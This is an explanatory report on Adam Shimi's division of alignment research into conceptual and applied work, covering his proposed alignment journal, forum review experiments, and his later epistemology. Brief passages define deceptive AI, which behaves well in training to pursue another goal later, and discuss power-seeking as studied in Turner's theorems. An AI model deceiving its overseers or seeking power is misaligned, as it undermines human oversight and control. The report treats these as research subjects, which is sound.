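# Adam Shimi's division of alignment research into conceptual and applied work

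## Alignment research before the split, and the proposal for a journal in January 2021

In 2022, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi set up Refine, an incubator at the company Conjecture for people with new ideas in the field. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (Shimi, 2021) had divided the field's work into two kinds. Conceptual research clarifies alignment's problems and ideas and looks for approaches to them, while applied research tests those ideas experimentally or adapts existing fields, such as machine learning, to alignment. Shimi thought that both were necessary and that conceptual research was short of people, venues and prestige.

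Alignment is the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue what people intend. The standard academic definition is looser. Rune Nyrup (2026), reviewing *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, reports it as requiring that an AI system's goals or values fit human values and interests "in some sense". Much conceptual work tries to specify that sense. Researchers publish and debate much of this work on the Alignment Forum, a website linked to the discussion site LessWrong, where posts take the place of papers and comments are at best a substitute for peer review.

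Shimi recalls that when the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was pretty much the whole field. Its staff worked on theory, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI described how they came to it in a comment under Shimi's August post. They had tried to sketch how to align a highly capable AI and immediately ran into puzzles about self-reference (how an agent reasons about itself) and counterfactuals (what would happen if it took an action it will not in fact take). They wanted to resolve these puzzles so that they could return to the sketch. Bensinger saw confusion about decision theory as a sign that researchers were badly placed to design such an AI, just as someone who does not know whether chess is computable is badly placed to design a chess program. He did not expect decision theory itself to make an AI safe.

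Other researchers started from existing neural networks. Shimi supposed that many of them had to define themselves against MIRI, whose leading figures took little interest in their work. According to Bensinger, MIRI's staff came to expect advanced AI sooner, doubted that they could finish the theory in time, and from 2017 opened new lines of research alongside it, some with software experiments. By 2021, Shimi judged that the experimental side of the field had far more researchers and publications, but gave no count.

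Deconfusion means making a muddled idea clear enough to reason with. For example, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, distinguishes the objective a system is trained on from the objective it pursues once trained, and examines when the two differ. Formalization means stating an idea as a mathematical model or a program, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl did for causation with diagrams of variables and arrows, and rules for working out what an intervention would change. Bensinger pointed out that Pearl had done both deconfusion and formalization. The result of deconfusion need not be mathematical, but Shimi had met many people who concluded from MIRI's work that they needed very advanced mathematics to contribute at all, and he had once believed it too.

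Prosaic alignment assumes that people will build advanced AI with roughly today's machine learning methods. One example is AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges between them. Prosaic work can be theoretical. Debate is meant for ordinary machine learning systems, but it began largely as a theoretical argument. It is also an example, discussed below, of work that conferences did not want.

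### The proposed journal

In January 2021 Shimi posted *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* on the Alignment Forum. He began with the practical question of where to publish work that was hard to place in existing venues. Examples included *Risks from Learned Optimization* and *Logical Induction*, a 2016 MIRI paper on assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Much of the research on the Forum itself was also hard to place.

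Shimi saw problems with both how alignment papers were reviewed and how people found them. A paper accepted at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, would probably get useful reviews, but the reviewers were unlikely to examine it as alignment researchers would. A paper that stayed on the Forum or a preprint server might get no deep feedback at all. The work was also scattered, and people found new papers by following researchers they already knew, which made it easy to stay stuck with the first approach they came across.

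Shimi's remedy was a Journal of AI Alignment (JAA), rather than a conference, because authors could submit at any time and nobody would have to organise a meeting. The board would have one editor from each big lab and perhaps some independent researchers. An editor would send each submission to reviewers, at least one from a different part of alignment, and moderate their exchange with the authors until the paper was accepted or rejected. Authors would have to explain how the work was useful for aligning AI and write a separate document on its information hazards, meaning the harm that spreading it could cause. Reviewers would sign their reviews, which would appear beside the paper, free for anyone to read.

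Shimi answered some likely objections in advance. A journal would not create pressure to publish or perish as long as employers and funders did not tie jobs and grants to it, and none of the big alignment organisations was pushing for publication (MIRI kept its research private by default). Losing anonymity would matter little because reviewers in a small field are hardly anonymous anyway. By the end of a PhD, Shimi could usually tell which of the few competent reviewers had written a given report. Shimi also thought researchers should not put hazardous papers on the internet at all, even behind a paywall.

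The plan lacked someone to carry it out. Shimi made what he called a wild guess that one person or a small team would need six months to a year to build the website and submission system. Running the journal would be a part-time or full-time job. Shimi offered to help design the journal and review for it, but did not want to build or run it.

David Manheim, who had published in health security journals, thought the field could bear the costs of a journal but would not benefit from one. Computer scientists already shared their work faster through preprints and conference talks, while journal articles are often a year out of date when they appear. A separate journal could further isolate safety researchers from mainstream AI, and it would do little for their careers because narrow journals count for little on academic measures of prestige. Manheim also did not believe that its reviews would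 go deeper than researchers' existing informal discussions. If someone insisted on a journal, Manheim thought it should be an overlay journal, which reviews and selects papers that stay on a preprint server.

Shimi liked the overlay idea, which might remove the need for a full-time administrator. In response to the worry about careers, Shimi noted that computer science papers usually go from preprint to conference to journal, so authors could take a paper to NeurIPS first and send the JAA an extended version. Shimi mostly granted that a journal's reviews would be no deeper than private discussion, and perhaps a little shallower, but expected them to be deeper than the comments on the Forum. The only serious review Shimi knew of for this kind of research took place in private Google documents that authors shared with people they knew. Readers could not see those comments, and newcomers without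 the right contacts could not get such comments on their own drafts.

Manheim's fear of isolation has proved fairly accurate, though a journal was not the cause. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, later described a community that had built "its own parallel universe for knowledge creation", in which young researchers train, find funding and publish their work without leaving.

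Some commenters wanted a textbook instead of a journal. Shimi replied that the field was not ready for one, because the opening chapters would differ between research directions and almost nothing was settled enough to include. A commenter answered that psychology textbooks routinely present three incompatible theories of the same thing, but Shimi still disagreed. If researchers had so little common ground, though, a journal's reviewers would also have had little to judge submissions against, a weakness in the plan that Shimi did not address.

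### Prestige

Ryan Carey argued that a journal or conference exists mainly to certify that work is good, which helps a field and its researchers' careers grow, and that only a prestigious venue can do this. Carey thought that by default the JAA would rank no higher than *Futures* or the AGI journal, where publication certified nothing. Another commenter had heard safety researchers say that work published at AGI was probably not worth reading. Carey added that a weak journal can do harm, and noted that even Pearl's *Journal of Causal Inference*, in a somewhat more advanced field, had drawn criticism on Twitter. A commenter on an earlier proposal, *Idea: Open Access AI Safety Journal*, had raised the same worry, warning that people might come to think of AI safety as the fringe field that publishes in that one journal. The commenter also thought a half-hearted attempt would be worse than none,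 because its failure would use up the goodwill that a serious attempt needed.

Carey argued that the prestigious venues were becoming more open to safety papers. Several conferences had added keywords for safety, so authors could now expect reviewers to be neutral or slightly sympathetic on average. The venues had accepted about ten safety papers in the previous year, and their authors would review submissions under the same keywords the next time. *Logical Induction* and debate remained very hard to publish, and researchers felt some pressure to write more conventional papers. Carey disliked this but considered it an acceptable trade-off for belonging to a high-prestige field.

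Carey expected the balance to change in a year and a half to three years. Shimi asked what exactly would have to change, and got an unusually specific answer. Carey would want most of the following to be true:

- Safety researchers publish three to ten times as many papers a year as the field of causal inference did at the time.
- About three strongly committed tenured professors at top-ten universities, and about three more sympathetic ones with some 10,000 citations each, want to edit the journal.
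- More than 20 great papers a year cannot get into the other top AI journals. Carey put the current figure at about two.
- There is a better than 20% chance that some other group will start a similar but worse journal within three years.

Carey and Shimi disagreed most about the third condition, although neither pointed this out. Shimi thought a lot of the research on the Forum had no suitable venue, while Carey counted two papers. They could both be right if most Forum research was not written as papers, or was not great, but in that case they should have debated those points instead.

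A commenter who agreed with Carey about the timing saw a deeper problem. Many people on the Forum, the commenter argued, had chosen subjects that mattered for existential risk and that academia neglected because they lacked prestige. If a journal made such a subject respectable, those researchers and their funders would move on to the next neglected one. The commenter saw no easy way for an academic journal to give prestige to work that avoids it. This fairly describes how some people chose their problems, but it is a less persuasive reason to do without reviews, which an author can use whether or not the subject is respectable.

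### Reviewing without a journal

Some commenters questioned whether peer review gives useful feedback. One, who had a few publications in physics, said the only helpful remark they had received from referees was about a typo in an equation, and that the rest was gatekeeping. They later softened this view after hearing that review does sometimes work, and thought people would put more effort into a review if asked personally than they put into responding to a public post. Another commenter said that referees mostly do quality control, while suggestions that advance research, such as "combine your X with this Y", tend to come over coffee or in a shared document.

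As a fallback, Shimi proposed a way to give authors feedback without a journal. Willing reviewers would sign up on the Alignment Forum. An author would spend a token to request a review, and an administrator would assign a reviewer, who had to summarise the work, set out its strengths and problems, and propose new ideas. Once the administrators approved the review, the reviewer would earn a token to spend on a review of their own post. Established users might start with a few tokens, and newcomers could earn one by writing a clear summary of existing research. A sceptic of the journal was interested enough to try this as an experiment.

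On 16 February 2021, in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, Shimi announced a smaller project, without tokens, with Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret. They planned to review Forum posts in depth, ask authors and readers whether the reviews helped, and perhaps draw up guidelines for an official process. The LessWrong team supported them, but the project was unofficial. Shimi, Collman and Perret wrote in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* that they wanted a better idea of what peer review for alignment would look like.

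The suggestions they received show how awkward the material was to review. John Wentworth wanted the Forum to keep tolerating half-formed ideas, but also to let authors invite serious attacks on ideas they were confident in, and he offered five posts for this. Shimi had a similar idea, which included tagging the post as peer-reviewed "for prestige and reference", so prestige was still one of the aims. Collman worried that reviewing whole research agendas would favour directions that are clear and simple to justify.

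The first review covered a post by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had requested the review. The post asked what people could build with a trillion times (twelve orders of magnitude) more computing power, and used the answer to argue that transformative AI might come soon. In the comments on *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, Kokotajlo thanked the reviewers but said they had wrongly taken the argument to assume that this much computing power would arrive soon. Kokotajlo did not expect that, and meant only that anyone confident that twelve orders of magnitude would be enough should give more weight to six being enough. Shimi admitted misreading a sentence and revised the objection, arguing that examples built for twelve orders of magnitude are no evidence about six.

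The discussion then turned to how to redistribute probability when evidence rules out a possibility. Kokotajlo would spread it proportionally over the remaining possibilities. Another participant replied with an example using two coin tosses. A player scores 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if it lands tails and the second heads, and 3 if both land tails, so the chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. Learning that the second coin landed heads rules out a 3, but the chance of a 1 stays at 50% and the chance of a 2 rises to 50%. Similarly, a reader could accept that twelve orders of magnitude suffice and hardly change their view of whether six would. Kokotajlo thought this made a fair amount of sense but kept his conclusion. The physicist's referees had offered nothing like this example, but it came from the argument after the review, and the review itself had started with a misreading.

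Jérémy Perret wrote the second review, of Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda on how a system could learn norms from feedback when no piece of feedback is fully trustworthy. Perret objected that language, Demski's main example, has no single correct usage to aim at, that a technical section near the end belonged in a separate post, and that Demski had not argued in the agenda that the listed requirements were critical for safety. None of the methods Demski suggested was satisfying, but Perret did not count this as a fault because the document was meant to lay out open problems. The review did not end with the verdict that an editor of the JAA would have needed.

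People still wanted reviews after the trial. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, one of the people behind LessWrong's annual review of older posts reported that many in the field wished for more of a review process, and asked them to try reviewing alignment posts from 2021. Rohin Shah, whom the post had named, doubted that this would help. Shah thought the reviewers would have to reason better than the authors, and expected them to repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing. When told that reviewers need only make different mistakes, Shah agreed but still did not expect them to catch the errors. Complaints about feedback also continued. In *An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies*, the team planning a new journal in 2026 called feedback on forums and preprints "extremely uneven".

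None of these experiments addressed Carey's objection. In January, Shimi had told Carey that the position made sense and took most of the proposal's concerns into account. In August, however, Shimi said that neither Carey's objection nor Manheim's had been convincing at all, but that the disagreement had been impossible to pinpoint. Both Shimi and Carey had cited *Logical Induction* as a paper that was hard to publish in the big venues. Shimi saw this as a reason to start a journal, while Carey saw it as a tolerable exception in a field whose access to those venues was improving. Shimi would later answer that access was improving only for applied research, but had not yet drawn that distinction in January.

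## The August 2021 post and the objections to it

Shimi drew the distinction in a post on 30 August 2021. He defined conceptual research as including both deconfusion and the search for solutions to the problems that deconfusion brings up. He named two existing fields for applied researchers to adapt: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and deep learning, which uses large neural networks.

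He listed five conceptual topics without explaining them, presumably because regular readers of the Forum knew them all:

- Deception: an AI system behaves well in training because this helps it pursue a different goal later.
- HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH": an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers a question with the help of assistants, who each have assistants of their own, and so on without end.
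- Universality: roughly, whether an overseer can know everything relevant that the system under its supervision knows.
- Abstraction: which details of a complicated system people can ignore and still predict what matters to them.
- Power-seeking: the tendency of agents with very different goals to gather resources and keep their options open.

Shimi gave no example of applied research alongside these. An applied project on deception might involve training a small model and checking whether it learns to deceive.

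Shimi did not mean to separate good research from bad, or real research from fake, and he expected some work to fall in the middle. In a comment he added that he was dividing pieces of research, not researchers, so a single project can contain both kinds. The Forum's tag for AI posts already had a similar division, but Shimi thought its names were far worse and suggested changing them. He granted that his own division was obvious, but thought it worth stating because people lost sight of it when they argued. He had himself called conceptual work "real alignment research" in several conversations, and realised hours later that he did not believe the other kind was fake.

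### The argument

Shimi began by claiming that each kind of research fails alone. If only conceptual research succeeded, people would know in the abstract what to do but could not turn that knowledge into a working system in time. If only applied research succeeded, they would be very good at building and understanding models but would have no principled idea of what to be careful about or how to steer them. Shimi called alignment a common-payoff game, in which all players win or lose together, and concluded that it makes no sense to call either kind of research more important.

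That conclusion does not follow, because two kinds of research can both be necessary while one is much scarcer, and Shimi's own complaint was that conceptual research was scarce. He needed a claim about where the next researcher or grant would do the most good, and the need for both kinds does not establish one. The premise is also partly true by definition. If a team running experiments arrives at a clearer idea of what deception is, that part of its work counts as conceptual, so applied research could never supply the missing understanding.

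Shimi now thought he should have proposed the journal specifically for conceptual research, and that Carey's case for the existing venues had covered only applied work. Carey's own exceptions, *Logical Induction* and debate, were both conceptual. As far as Shimi knew, machine learning conferences and journals almost never published conceptual research. Workshops accepted some of it, but a workshop paper counts for less in peer review and in getting jobs and tenure.

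This identifies where Shimi and Carey disagreed, which neither had managed to do in January, but it does not settle the disagreement because Carey had already acknowledged the drawback and accepted it. Shimi added that the drawback fell almost entirely on conceptual research, so making publishing easier for the field as a whole might not help conceptual researchers. His evidence was two papers and his own impression of the conferences.

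Shimi then explained why applied research had grown. It sits within machine learning, and it is experimental, whereas conceptual research can look strange and philosophical. It also uses programming, machine learning and data science, which universities teach and students find exciting. Conceptual research, he wrote, relied on a trickle of people who had struggled with the Alignment Forum long enough to know what was going on.

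These reasons are plausible, but Shimi had not measured the difference they explain when he wrote that applied research had "completely dwarfed" conceptual research. Good figures would be hard to produce. The split applies to pieces of research, so a headcount would have to divide many people's time between the two kinds, and a count of publications would depend on whether a Forum post counts as much as a conference paper.

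Later evidence is consistent with the claim but doesn't quantify it. In June 2026, Jack Clark reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, an alignment theory start-up, had founded a nonprofit called Sequent to pursue a range of under-resourced research bets, mostly theoretical ones. The founders called the approach of most leading AI companies "essentially reactive" because it yields methods that work but no principled insight into when they will fail. Sequent aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within a couple of years and to raise $100–150 million initially.

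Founders who are raising money have a reason to describe their subject as neglected. Sequent's theory also differs somewhat from Shimi's conceptual research. It includes learning theory and game theory, and adapting existing fields like these to alignment is applied research by Shimi's definition. So even if theory was short of money in 2026, conceptual research may not have been equally short of it.

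Shimi had written the post out of frustration at always having to defend conceptual research. He ended his argument by claiming that researchers resisted it because they were still pushing against MIRI's old influence, although the balance had since reversed. This was a guess about other people's motives, and he quoted no applied researcher who felt this way. Someone with no memory of MIRI's dominance could still doubt that more conceptual research would produce results. Shimi's answer to this doubt was mostly a hope that the two groups would collaborate. Applied researchers would run experiments on conceptual ideas and criticise them from a more concrete perspective, and conceptual researchers would find ways in which applied proposals could fail. He did not explain in the post how to tell a good conceptual result from a bad one.

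Shimi claimed only in his replies to comments, not in the post, that the two kinds of research need different epistemic standards, meaning different tests of what counts as knowledge. He told Bensinger that they have "very different methods, epistemic standards and needs in terms of field-building". He did not specify what the standards were.

### Philosophy, mathematics and engineering

The distinction reminded one commenter of an older scheme, and Shimi responded in an appendix. In *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI had proposed that research on Friendly AI, an old name for alignment, should move from philosophy to mathematics to engineering, as research on causation had. Shimi thought this no longer fitted the field. He wrote that the vast majority of researchers saw no hope of formalizing all of philosophy and then implementing the result. He also objected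 that the scheme limited applied researchers to building exactly what the mathematics specified, though they had plenty of insights of their own. Conceptual research was likewise reduced to turning philosophy into mathematics, although he thought informal deconfusion often helped more.

Bensinger read Muehlhauser's blog post as describing research in which people start from fuzzy puzzles, like those philosophers debate, and try to make their work more formal. He did not think Muehlhauser had wanted to formalize all of philosophy. Bensinger imagined that Muehlhauser also wanted to stop people from treating formal and informal work as opposites, and from assuming that every topic philosophers have discussed belongs to them.

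Shimi admitted that he had exaggerated. He had been describing his impression of MIRI's older work, that researchers must formalize every related philosophical problem in mathematics and then implement the answers. He gave several reasons why few people shared that view. Some doubted that anyone could formalize so much, and if advanced AI came soon, there would be no time to try. If advanced AI came from neural networks, people would need a way to align those networks rather than write a perfectly aligned system from scratch.

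Bensinger still could not tell which parts Shimi meant. If the view was only an impression, outsiders had misunderstood MIRI, but Shimi also argued against it as though MIRI had really held it. Shimi never quite cleared this up. He replied that he remembered the agenda as requiring answers to many philosophical questions, and that it had always seemed to him to be more about building a perfectly rational AI than an aligned one.

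According to Bensinger, perfect rationality is unachievable, and rationality is not enough for good outcomes. MIRI wanted to be less confused about reasoning and decision-making because this might make it easier to find designs that people could control. With such a design, people might be able to understand what cognitive work a system was doing, make sure it used no computing power on problems they had not intended it to solve, and limit how much thinking it put into a task.

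Bensinger made the stronger case about what MIRI believed, though he conceded that MIRI had done "a terrible job" of explaining itself. Shimi's distinction does not depend on what MIRI believed. Muehlhauser's scheme is a sequence that ends in engineering, whereas Shimi expected applied researchers to discover things that conceptual researchers had missed, and Bensinger did not dispute that. Shimi also had a good point about causation, Muehlhauser's main example. Even this best case of philosophy becoming mathematics was apparently unfinished, because Scott Garrabrant of MIRI had since argued, in work on what he called finite factored sets, that some of Pearl's assumptions were unwarranted.

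### Does a clear idea have to be a formal one?

Shortly before the August post, Shimi had warned researchers not to confuse deconfusion with formalization. A LessWrong commenter had objected that someone who is truly no longer confused about a concept should need little further effort to formalize it, and that someone who can't formalize it should take this as a warning that they may still be confused. One test is to try to write a computer program that has the relevant property. The program may be useless, but writing it tests one's understanding, and some formal work that looks premature may be this kind of test.

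Shimi replied that how clear an idea needs to be depends on its intended use. Building a concept into a program requires a formal version of it, but researchers had got a great deal of value from the concepts of deception, HCH and universality without formalizing them. The commenter then restated the position at length, and Shimi agreed with almost all of it, including the central claim that a totally deconfused concept should permit a mathematical model or a program. He still maintained that deconfusion can be useful before it reaches that point, especially in a field at such an early stage.

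Shimi conceded more here than he seemed to notice. If a fully deconfused idea can be formalized, then an idea that has resisted formalization for years is probably still somewhat confused, however often people use it. But formalizing an idea does not guarantee that it is clear. The commenter had given three examples of formal work: Alex Turner's on power-seeking, John Wentworth's on abstraction, and Garrabrant's on Cartesian frames, a way of modelling an agent and its environment. Shimi thought that only Wentworth's work had completely deconfused its subject. He found Turner's very promising, but said that researchers could not yet apply it unambiguously to all the subgoals that agents with different goals would share.

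### Other ways to draw the line

Bensinger was also unsure where MIRI's research belonged. He would normally have called it conceptual, because it was so far from prosaic alignment. But MIRI's newer projects, which looked for entirely new foundations for optimization, included software experiments. Shimi's definition counted experiments that test conceptual ideas as applied research. Shimi answered that the experiments were applied and the rest was conceptual. He acknowledged that this applied research lacked the usual advantages, since it did not fit the big machine learning conferences or any accepted paradigm of modern AI.

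Bensinger then proposed a grid with one axis running from prosaic to novel AI and the other from whiteboards to code. He placed himself far towards novel AI, though not as far as in 2015, and treated whether the bigger obstacles were whiteboard problems or code problems as a separate question. Shimi thought the grid was valuable but not an alternative to his distinction. In his view, the grid described which route to aligned AI people found most promising, whereas he was separating types of research that work differently and need different things to grow.

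The grid is more useful than this suggests. Its whiteboard and code categories describe methods, and they come close to what Shimi meant by conceptual and applied. Where research falls on the axis from prosaic to novel AI also affects how easily it can grow. Work on debate was hard to publish even though it was about ordinary machine learning. Shimi expected MIRI's experiments, which were not about ordinary machine learning, to be hard to publish too. His distinction explains the difficulty only for debate, while the grid explains it for both.

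Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, suggested that the real difference might be that conceptual researchers openly discuss artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, while applied researchers mainly discuss existing algorithms and hope that the results will scale. Shimi agreed that the two clusters look like that but was not convinced that this was the most relevant difference, because their methods differ too. He classified Byrnes's post *Value loading in the human brain* as applied research because it adapted neuroscience and cognitive science to alignment, and Byrnes's *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* as conceptual, even though much of it was about existing algorithms.

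### Four cases compared

The table sorts Byrnes's two posts, MIRI's experiments and Turner's power-seeking theorems under each scheme. Turner proved that, under certain conditions, the best strategy for most possible goals tends to keep many options open. Shimi's column gives his own verdicts, except that he named power-seeking only as a topic and did not sort the individual theorems. Neither Bensinger nor Byrnes sorted any of these cases, so entries marked "inferred" are this report's application of their criteria.

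| Work | Shimi | Bensinger's grid | Byrnes's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's software experiments outside machine learning | Applied | Novel AI, code (inferred) | Conceptual (inferred) |
| *Value loading in the human brain* | Applied | Whiteboard, unclear whether prosaic or novel (inferred) | Unclear, since it is about brains (inferred) |
| *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* | Conceptual | Whiteboard, closer to prosaic (inferred) | Mostly applied (inferred) |
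| Turner's power-seeking theorems | Conceptual, going by the topic | Whiteboard, relevant to both prosaic and novel AI (inferred) | Conceptual (inferred) |

Byrnes's two posts are both written arguments at the whiteboard end of the grid, yet Shimi put them in different categories. He could do this because his definition of applied research covers both running experiments and adapting an existing field, and the post on the brain does only the second. If Shimi wanted to separate research by its methods, as he told Byrnes, it is strange to separate two posts that both rely on written argument.

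Turner's theorems raise a similar problem. They clarify a concept, so they are conceptual, but they use the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, one of the fields that Shimi said applied researchers adapt. Shimi seems to have classified the work on power-seeking by the idea people were trying to clarify, but the post on the brain by the field Byrnes borrowed from. He could reply that the theorems fall between conceptual and applied work, which he allowed for. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith uses "conceptual" only for research that neither experiments nor formal methods can evaluate, which would probably exclude the theorems.

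MIRI's experiments are the hardest case for Shimi's division, because "experimental" has a broad and a narrow sense. The ambiguity came up in another discussion of MIRI, recorded in *All of dxu's Comments + Replies*. Rohin Shah had read Shimi's phrase "experimental work" to mean mainstream alignment research on machine learning, and was confused that anyone in the field could take it to mean whatever people learn by running code. He allowed that unpublished experiments outside mainstream machine learning might explain the broader reading. Shimi's definition of applied research requires the broad sense, since he counted MIRI's experiments as applied, but his explanation of why applied research had grown holds only in the narrow sense. A funder who applied the definition literally and set money aside for conceptual research would have excluded MIRI's experiments, although Shimi had told Bensinger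 that they lacked the advantages that made other applied research easy to publish.

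## How to judge research that cannot be tested directly

Shimi had told Bensinger that conceptual and applied research have different epistemic standards, but he had not said what those standards were. Later in 2021 he approached the question by imagining the task of curing a disease that has not appeared yet. Nobody could collect data on such a disease or try drugs on it. He thought alignment researchers were in a similar position because they work on a problem nobody has seen, in a technology that does not exist.

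Shimi calls a way of producing knowledge an "epistemic strategy". Scientists typically make a claim about the world and then test it. Engineers try a solution, see how it fails and try again. Shimi wanted alignment researchers to use both strategies, but warned that neither comes with its usual guarantees. An experiment on a current language model is direct evidence only about that model, and researchers need a separate argument that the result will carry over to a far more capable system. Similarly, a fix that works on a toy problem may fail on the real one, where people may get only one attempt.

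Because applied work needs this extra argument, the division Shimi made in August is less clear. Applied researchers can run experiments, but inferences from their results to advanced AI are as hard to check as anything in conceptual research.

An experimental neuroscientist told Shimi that their field was not so different from alignment, because although brains exist, researchers are often unsure which experiments on them would be informative. Shimi agreed that almost every discipline relies on more than predicting and testing. But he thought alignment was still worse off, and compared it to trying to cure a brain disease with access only to the brains of our distant evolutionary ancestors.

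### Power-seeking and the simplex algorithm

Shimi looked for other strategies in theoretical computer science, the study of what computers can compute and how long that takes. He used that field to explain what kind of knowledge Turner's theorems on power-seeking provide.

Turner and colleagues model an agent that moves between the states of a simple world, where each state carries a reward. They take a goal and rearrange it in every possible way by swapping rewards between states. They show that in worlds with certain symmetries, the best policy for most of these rearrangements keeps options open.

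Suppose an agent stands at a fork and cares only about where it ends up. The left path ends at A, while the right path leads to another fork, from which the agent can reach B or C. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these end points. The highest reward is at A in two of them and at B or C in the other four, so in four of the six cases the agent should go right, where it still has a choice. If the right path led to 99 end points, the agent should go right in 99 of every 100 cases.

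Shimi compared this to smoothed analysis, a method for measuring how long an algorithm takes. Complexity theorists usually judge an algorithm by the input on which it is slowest. The simplex algorithm, which finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints, does very badly by this measure because its running time grows exponentially on some inputs, yet it is fast in practice. Averaging over all inputs would not reliably show how fast an algorithm is in practice either, since nobody knows which inputs people will use.

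Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng found a measure between worst-case and average-case running time. They average the running time over small random changes to each input, then take the worst result. Shimi pictured running time as height in a flat landscape with a few high, very steep peaks. A small step off a peak leads back to flat ground, so the bad inputs hardly ever matter.

In Shimi's analogy, goals take the place of inputs, and the peaks are goals that give an agent no reason to seek power. People using the simplex algorithm want to avoid the peaks, but people working on alignment want to reach one. If the peaks are rare, and small changes turn them into power-seeking goals, they will be hard to find.

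He acknowledged the theorems' limits. They do not show that every goal leads to power-seeking. They also do not give the probability that a real system will seek power, because nobody picks an AI system's goals at random from all the rearrangements. They apply to the best possible policy for a goal, which a trained system may not follow.

The analogy also makes the theorems sound stronger than they are. Spielman and Teng make small changes to an input, so they learn what happens close to it. Turner counts all the rearrangements of a goal, including some that look nothing like the original. The theorems therefore establish how common power-seeking is across a family of goals, but not how easily a designer who aims at a safe goal will miss it. Safe goals are not always rare either, since they make up a third of the total in the example with three end points.

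Shimi treated two other arguments in the same way. Goodhart's law says that when people optimize hard for a measure, it tends to stop tracking the thing it stands for. One objection is that human wants change, so there is no fixed thing for the measure to stand for. Shimi answered with reduction, a method for comparing how hard two problems are. He argued that if hitting a fixed target is already hard, hitting a moving one should be at least as hard, though he granted that people dispute whether the moving target is the harder problem.

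The Orthogonality Thesis holds that an AI system's competence does little to limit what goals it can have. Shimi compared it to three results about P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Each result rules out one proof technique, and the thesis similarly rules out arguing that a system will adopt human values simply because it is competent.

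### Six assumptions

By June 2022 Shimi was working at Conjecture. In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022), he listed six assumptions that researchers in other fields can often make without noticing. Epistemological vigilance is the habit of stating and questioning such assumptions. He took the term from French sociologists who had borrowed it from the philosopher Gaston Bachelard.

- Boundedness: the problem has limits that people can estimate. A bridge engineer knows roughly how much force to expect, but nobody knows how much a future AI system could work out and change, except that it must obey the laws of physics.
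- Direct access: researchers can experiment on the thing they study. Geologists and archaeologists often cannot, and in 2022 nobody could experiment on an AI system able to optimize the world strongly.
- Iterability: people can fail safely and try again. The engineers of the Apollo programme tested parts until they stopped breaking, but a failure with a powerful enough AI system might be the last.
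- Relaxed ergodicity: averaging over what a system might do now gives a good estimate of what it will do later, as with gas molecules in a box. Strong optimization makes improbable outcomes probable, so the average misleads.
- Closedness: researchers can study the problem in isolation. Attackers have broken into secure computers by measuring the power a chip uses, a detail that formal models of security usually leave out.
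- Newtonian response: people can predict the effect of an intervention without a detailed model of what is inside. Cancer cells violate this when a drug blocks some of their signalling pathways and they adapt by using others.

Shimi thought each of these difficulties also occurs in other fields, but that their combination is unique to alignment, where one difficulty makes another worse. If there is no limit on what a system can do, a failed first attempt could be arbitrarily bad, which undermines iterability. If people cannot safely iterate, they cannot wait for the system to exist before studying it, so the lack of direct access becomes much more serious. Systems that exploit overlooked details or adapt to interventions have more ways to reach improbable outcomes, which undermines relaxed ergodicity.

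Shimi asked researchers to examine the assumptions rather than reject them all, though Conjecture expected each to fail by default. Someone worried about boundedness, for example, could look for a solution that needs no limit, find a limit that really holds, or impose one. Assuming a limit because it makes a proof possible was, in his words, "not an argument, just a wish". He also connected the list to his division of the field, saying that conceptual researchers had done much of the work on closedness. Applied researchers examined it less often, perhaps because machine learning experiments usually treat the system as closed.

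One commenter rejected the view of optimization behind the list, arguing that engineers have already optimized the world to an extreme degree and that it is far from certain a superintelligence could do things ordinary humans cannot. Another reader replied that the issue was speed. If an AI system learned in a year or two how to do something that people would need a century to work out and defend against, their ability to get there eventually would not help them.

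The reply defends the worry about iterability well, but it partly concedes the point about boundedness. A system that does a century of human work in two years has a limit, even if a frightening one, and researchers could in principle estimate it.

### Cached methodologies

Shimi's *No One-Size-Fit-All Epistemic Strategy* criticises the belief that physics is a representative science. Physicists often assume that the function behind their data will be simple and mathematically well behaved. This has worked well in physics, but a strategy that works in one field may fail in another. Shimi wanted to describe sets of strategies and the circumstances in which each works. A commenter compared such schemes to advertisements for "one weird trick". The comparison fits some philosophies of science, but Shimi was arguing against relying on a single strategy.

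To find out what researchers needed, Conjecture's three-person epistemology team interviewed John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Abram Demski, Steven Byrnes, researchers at Conjecture and participants in Refine. Shimi reported in *Methodological Therapy* (2022) that the activities they most often described as difficult and resource-intensive were running experiments, formalizing intuitions, unifying scattered insights and proving theorems, in decreasing order of frequency.

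The team's reaction was that none of these is strictly necessary for producing knowledge, and Shimi gave a historical example for each:

- Einstein developed relativity without new experiments by working from known laws of physics.
- Faraday found the main principles of electromagnetism without formalizing them, through careful experiments and pictures of lines of force.
- The International Temperature Scale combines 14 different scales and ranges by interpolation, without unifying them in one theory.
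- Complexity theorists gathered evidence that P and NP differ, without a proof, by connecting the question to many other problems.

Shimi suspected that researchers sometimes do laborious work out of habit. He called such a habit a cached methodology, meaning a pattern for how research should proceed that its user has stopped noticing. Examples include the belief that a statement must be proved before anyone can know whether it is true, and the belief that experiments exist only to refute hypotheses, which can keep people from running experiments just to see what happens. Shimi used "therapy" to mean helping researchers notice these habits and showing them alternatives from the history of science. He adapted this approach from Bachelard, who had compared the process to psychoanalysis.

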